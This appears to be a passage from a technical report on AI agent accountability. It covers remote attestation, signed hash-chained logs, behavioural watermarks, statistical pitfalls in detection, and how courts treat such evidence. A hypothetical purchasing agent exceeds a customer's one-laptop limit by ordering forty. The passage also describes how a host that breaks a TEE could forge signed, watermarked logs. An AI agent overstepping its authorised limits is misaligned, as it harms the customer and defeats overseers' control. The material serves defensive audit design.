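The main weakness is that one successful attack could break several links at once. A host that defeats the TEE may get both the log-signing key and the watermark key. It could then produce a false log with a valid signature and a convincing watermark. An insurer who counted these as independent evidence would be misled. The supplier can keep the two keys apart by choosing the agent's actions on its own server and running only the tool calls on the reseller's machine. The watermark would then survive an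 attack on the reseller's TEE, but the insurer would have to trust the supplier more.

If the watermark key is sealed to a processor and that processor fails, nobody can open the key or run the detector. The runtime therefore needs a way to pass the key to a second attested machine, because a supplier that kept an ordinary backup could forge marks. The detector should run in trusted hardware too.

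The reseller might hand over a log without its session identifier. The verifier could try every identifier she had issued, but she would need a stricter threshold. With 1,000 unrelated sessions and a 1% false positive rate per session, she should expect about ten false matches. Lowering the rate per session to 0.001% would keep the chance of any false match at about 1%. By a rough calculation, the test would then need more than three times as many decisions.

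### Attesting each action or each session

Attesting everything again before every action would be slow. In Bodea and colleagues' measurements, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent, and about 0.2 for the input and output. Repeating all of this for 20 actions would take more than eight minutes. If the runtime reused the first three results and attested only the new input and output each time, the total would be about 30 seconds.

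The combined build has even less overhead because it attests the signing key once per session and uses that key for each action. ATI took about 24 microseconds to sign and store a log entry on a laptop. A second attestation during the session that repeats the startup measurement can detect that the host has restarted the machine with different software, so it may be worth a few seconds before a large order. It won't detect changes made to the program in memory since startup.

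### What to keep, and for how long

An attestation is useful later only if someone can still interpret it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that the person relying on it has to understand both the claim about the hardware and the identity of the code. The parties should therefore keep:

- the attestation, its certificates, and the vendor's firmware requirements at the time
- the source code, build instructions and reference value for that version of the agent
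- the signed log, the outsider's receipts and the customer's signed instructions
- the session identifier, the lists of available actions, and the means to run the watermark detector

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. The entries form a hash chain, but signatures are optional. A company that expects disputes should sign the entries anyway, because anyone can rebuild an unsigned chain.

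The EU's six-month legal minimum, where it applies, may be too short for a dispute, because a customer may have several years to bring a contract claim. The parties could keep the evidence until the deadline for claims has passed, and longer if a dispute has begun. They may also need to renew the signatures over such periods. The Technology Innovation Institute says it is contributing post-quantum protection to TRACE for this reason, but the key in the example Trust Record still uses an elliptic-curve method.

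### Protecting private data

A complete log can contain delivery addresses, prices and confidential instructions. ATI stores hashes of tool arguments instead of the arguments, but a hash doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If a competitor knows everything about an order except the quantity, it can hash every quantity from 1 to 1,000 and see which result matches the logged hash. The runtime can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it. It can then store that value with the encrypted contents.

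Separate encryption keys also let the company erase one customer's data by destroying the keys for those entries. Nobody can then read the entries, but the hash chain still verifies. The company should wait until any dispute has ended, because the evidence becomes unreadable too. Information in a public registry is harder to withdraw, so publishing only the log's root is safer.

Even an encrypted log can reveal who deals with whom. Nguyen and Husain warn that certificates and audit logs may expose relationships between organisations and how they communicate. The lists of available actions also need protection, because the probabilities assigned to those actions could help a competitor train an imitation of the agent.

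### When to leave out the watermark

A watermark adds little if the verifier will always receive the signed log, for example when a company runs its own agent and sends each signed entry straight to its insurer.

Behavioural watermarking also works poorly for short tasks like those in ToolBench, because a single log rarely contains enough evidence. To use it, the supplier would have to get probabilities from the model at every decision, protect another key and store the lists of available actions. If the agent uses an outside service that chooses the tool itself, the supplier may not be able to add a watermark.

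The watermark is more likely to be worth building when the supplier sells through resellers and the agent performs long tasks with many open choices, like those in ALFWorld. Before deciding, a supplier could measure how many open choices its agent makes in a typical task.

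## Judging a disputed record

Once a dispute begins, the verifier can use only the evidence that the parties created and kept. She should decide what she is testing before looking at any results, and check the watermark last.

### The order of the checks

1. Fix the claim and the error rate. The verifier writes down the exact claim, such as "the supplier's agent placed this order", along with the logs she will test, the hash of the watermark key and the false positive rate she will accept. If she chose the threshold after seeing the score, she could make almost any log pass or fail.
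2. Check signatures and freshness. She follows the log's signing key to the attestation and on to the vendor's root certificate. She then checks that the certificates were valid on the day of the order and that the session identifier matches the issuer's copy.
3. Compare measurements. The attested values should match reference values that someone other than the host can reproduce, and the firmware should meet the vendor's minimum version for that date.
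4. Look for gaps. The hash chain should be unbroken, every tool call should have a result, and the log's final root should match the one an outsider holds.
5. Compare the log with records held by others. The shop knows what it received, the card company knows what it paid, and the supplier knows what it billed. The consistency audit that Gao and colleagues propose is one version of this check.
6. Run the watermark test if it is still unclear whose agent acted.

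A failed check doesn't end the investigation. For example, a measurement may differ from its reference value because the supplier issued an update and forgot to publish the new value. The fifth check may also uncover a more reliable record for the sixth.

An intact, attested log usually makes the watermark unnecessary. The log identifies the program behind this particular order and records the quantity, while the watermark shows only that the supplier's agent probably chose the actions. A missing watermark would prove little if the agent had few real choices.

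There are two main exceptions. If the measurement covers only a public wrapper that can load any agent, the watermark may help identify which agent it loaded. The watermark also helps if the reseller could have broken into the trusted hardware, provided the watermark key was never on that machine.

### A verdict in three parts

Sokolov proposes reporting two findings side by side, one on permission and one on the platform. An action is *authorised* if it had valid approval when the agent took it, *unauthorised* if it did not, and *indeterminate* if the record is too incomplete to tell. The platform is *attested*, *contested* (the measurements don't match) or *expired*. All nine pairs are possible, but his experiment, which used an emulated security chip, covered only the three with an authorised action.

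The two findings are not fully independent. Sokolov's finding on permission relies on the agent's own record, so if the platform is contested, unapproved software may also have written the record of the customer's permission. A copy of the customer's limit stored outside the platform avoids this problem.

His terms for the platform also assume that an attestation exists. A log without one needs a fourth term, *missing*. Adding the watermark result gives these main combinations for the laptop dispute:

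| Permission | Platform | Watermark | What this supports | Innocent explanations to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Attested | Found | The supplier's agent acted within its permission | The customer signed a broader permission than it intended |
| Unauthorised | Attested | Found | The supplier's agent exceeded its permission | The customer raised the limit by phone and nobody recorded it |
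| Either | Attested | Not found | The approved program acted, on the evidence of the attestation alone | The agent had too few choices, or this version had no watermark |
| Authorised | Contested | Found | The supplier's agent probably acted, but in altered software | The reference values omit a recent update |
| Authorised | Contested | Not found | A substitute may have acted | The reference values omit a recent update, and the agent had too few choices |
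| Either | Expired | Not tested | The approved program ran at some time, but perhaps not during the order | A certificate lapsed before anyone checked it |
| Indeterminate | Missing | Found | The supplier's agent probably chose many of the actions | Someone lost the signatures when converting the file, or the match is a false positive |
| Indeterminate | Missing | Not found | Nothing about who acted | Someone lost the signatures, and the agent had too few choices |

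The verifier also has to consider that someone may have faked the evidence. An unsigned log with a watermark could be an old log in which someone changed a quantity, and a host with a stolen key could produce a valid attestation for the wrong agent.

### The laptop dispute with an intact log

Suppose the reseller ran the purchasing agent on its own server under the combined system of attestation, signed log and outside receipts. The customer has obtained the complete log, and the verifier wants to test whether the supplier's agent ordered the forty laptops.

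The signatures lead back to the chip vendor, and the session identifier matches the marketplace's copy. She builds the supplier's published code and gets the same measurement as the attestation. The hash chain is unbroken, and its final root matches the outsider's copy. The log contains the customer's limit of one laptop, the shop's warning about refunds and the agent's order for forty. The shop's records also show an order for forty laptops, and the supplier's bill includes a task at the time of the order.

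The verdict is that the order was unauthorised but attested. The supplier's agent placed the order, so the supplier was wrong to say that its agent never handled it. The agent also exceeded the customer's limit. The refund warning is missing from the reseller's version of the log, so someone removed it. The verifier can reach this verdict without the watermark.

Some doubt remains because the reseller owned the server and could have attacked the hardware. The supplier's bill makes this less likely, since a cheaper agent would not normally generate a charge from the supplier. If the attested measurement had belonged to a different program and there had been no such charge, the same checks would have suggested that a substitute was used. In either case, the contracts determine who pays for the laptops.

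### The laptop dispute with an edited log

Now suppose the reseller hands over an unsigned list of actions, with the tools renamed and the refund warning missing. Nobody else kept a signed copy or a root. The verifier has no signatures or measurements to check, so the platform finding is "missing".

The shop has an order for forty laptops and a copy of the page with the warning, and the customer has its original request for one laptop. These records establish that the order was real and unauthorised and that the reseller's log is incomplete, but they don't identify the agent.

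The bills can give the verifier a starting estimate. Suppose the reseller charged its customers for 200 purchases that month, all now in dispute, while the supplier charged the reseller for only ten. Before considering other evidence about the laptop order, the verifier should put the chance that it came from the supplier's agent at about 5%.

#### Why the base rate matters

Suppose a watermark test finds 90% of the supplier's logs and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag nine of the supplier's ten logs and about two of the other 190. About 83% of the flagged logs are therefore the supplier's:

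9 / (9 + 1.9) ≈ 0.83

A false positive rate of 1% can thus leave a 17% chance that a flagged log came from somewhere else. The result depends heavily on how many logs were the supplier's to begin with and how often the test finds the mark:

| Supplier's logs among the 200 | Share of them found | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
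| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 21% |

The last row is closest to the laptop order, which may have involved only two open choices. By a rough calculation, a verifier would detect the mark left by a keyed exponential race in such an order only about 5% of the time, even if the log was unedited. A flag would then be wrong about four times out of five. A missing mark would lower the verifier's estimate of the chance that the supplier's agent was responsible only from 5% to 4.8%, compared with about 0.5% using the test that finds 90% of marked logs.

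The verifier should therefore report that the watermark can't show who placed this order. She can learn more by checking whether any of the supplier's ten charges matches the order's time. If one does, the supplier's agent is the likelier source, but if none does, a substitute probably placed the order. The supplier wrote the bills for these charges, so they are more convincing if the reseller received and paid them before the dispute began.

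### Many suspects and mixed pools

The calculation applies when the verifier tests one supplier's key, named in advance. If she asked 20 suppliers to test the same log, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false match would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). To keep the overall rate at 1%, each test would need a rate of about 0.05%, which requires more evidence from the log.

A detector can assign a real mark to the wrong owner even when its search corrects for the number of candidates, as AgentAnchor's does. Rahaman and colleagues found this error in eight of 2,970 tests on edited logs. In the simulated shop, after the team erased 30% of the steps, the detector named the right owner for five of 30 logs and a wrong one for two. All eight errors had the smallest p-value the test could produce, so a low p-value did not rule them out. Such a value means that the log probably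 carries some mark made with the key being tested, but the detector may still have misread the owner's identifier.

Pooling creates another problem if the logs have different origins. Suppose each of the reseller's 200 logs contains ten choices as open as the earlier laptop example, where a marked choice scored 0.69 above the unmarked average. The supplier's ten logs would then contribute 100 marked choices. If the verifier pooled all 200 logs, the expected *z* would be

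(100 × 0.69) / √2,000 ≈ 1.5

This is below the threshold of 2.33, so the test would probably fail to detect the supplier's agent. If she pooled only 50 logs, ten from the supplier's agent and 40 from another agent, the expected *z* would be about 3.1 and the test would probably detect the mark.

The result depends on which logs the verifier pools, so she should choose them before running the test, using information that is independent of the watermark, such as billing dates. If she tried different groups until one passed, she would again be running many tests and reporting the best result.

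### What courts accept

An insurer can set its own standard of proof, but a court must follow rules of evidence. In US federal courts, the threshold for authenticating a record is low. Rule 901(a) requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party offering it claims (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, 2017). Testimony from someone with knowledge of the item can be enough. The reseller might therefore get even its edited log admitted if an employee testified that it came from the company's system. The other side could still challenge the log, and the jury could decide not to believe it.

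Rule 901(b)(9) (GovInfo, 2011) also allows evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". This suits a signed log, because an engineer can explain how the recorder works. Under Rule 902(13) (U.S. Courts), a qualified person can certify such a record in writing, so no witness has to authenticate it in court. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that this rule took effect in December 2017 together with Rule 902(14), which covers copies of electronic data. Experts commonly authenticate such copies by comparing hashes.

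A certificate doesn't make a record reliable. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) stresses this in discussing a draft Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert. If the output is equivalent to an expert's opinion, the party would have to show that the method is reliable and was applied reliably. The log of a purchase would probably fall outside this rule, since it records events and contains no opinion.

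A watermark result is closer to an expert's opinion. The supplier would probably need a witness to explain the test, and that witness would have to meet Rule 702, the existing standard for experts. Based on the notes to the draft Rule 707, a judge might ask whether the method has been independently evaluated, whether the other side has access to the system, and whether anyone has validated the method in circumstances similar to the case. Behavioural watermarks would currently be weak on all three points, because their designers ran most of the published tests, the detector needs a secret key, and the simulated households and shops used in testing differ from real purchases.

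The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with generative AI. A party that alleges a fake would first have to offer evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft covers text, so it could apply if the reseller had used a language model to rewrite its log. The conflict with the shop's records might be enough to trigger the higher standard. The usual standard would still apply to a log that an employee edited by hand.

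Neither draft is close to becoming law. Furman writes that courts have faced few deepfake disputes, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with one. In June 2026, the committee above Furman's decided not to act on Rule 707 for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already reported that the rule was more than three years away at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

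*Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian judges received new guidance on such evidence in October 2026. The guidance is not binding and creates no new law. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, it applies existing principles such as authentication, reliability and chain of custody, which is the history of who has held an item. Under the guidance, judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists. Lee describes an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. By the same reasoning, a supplier that wanted to discredit an attested log would need some evidence that the reseller had attacked the server, not just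 research showing that such attacks are possible.

Standards bodies specify how to make and check technical evidence, but they don't decide what it proves in court. The Internet Engineering Task Force has standardised a token format for attestation claims. Its vocabulary for a verifier's conclusions, still a draft when Sokolov wrote, has four levels: none, affirming, warning and contraindicated. Sokolov provisionally matches "affirming" to his "attested", and both "warning" and "contraindicated" to "contested".

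No court appears to have ruled on whether remote attestation or a behavioural watermark can prove which agent acted. The customer, reseller and supplier could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in their contracts which records each must keep, who will examine them, and what error rate the examiner will use.
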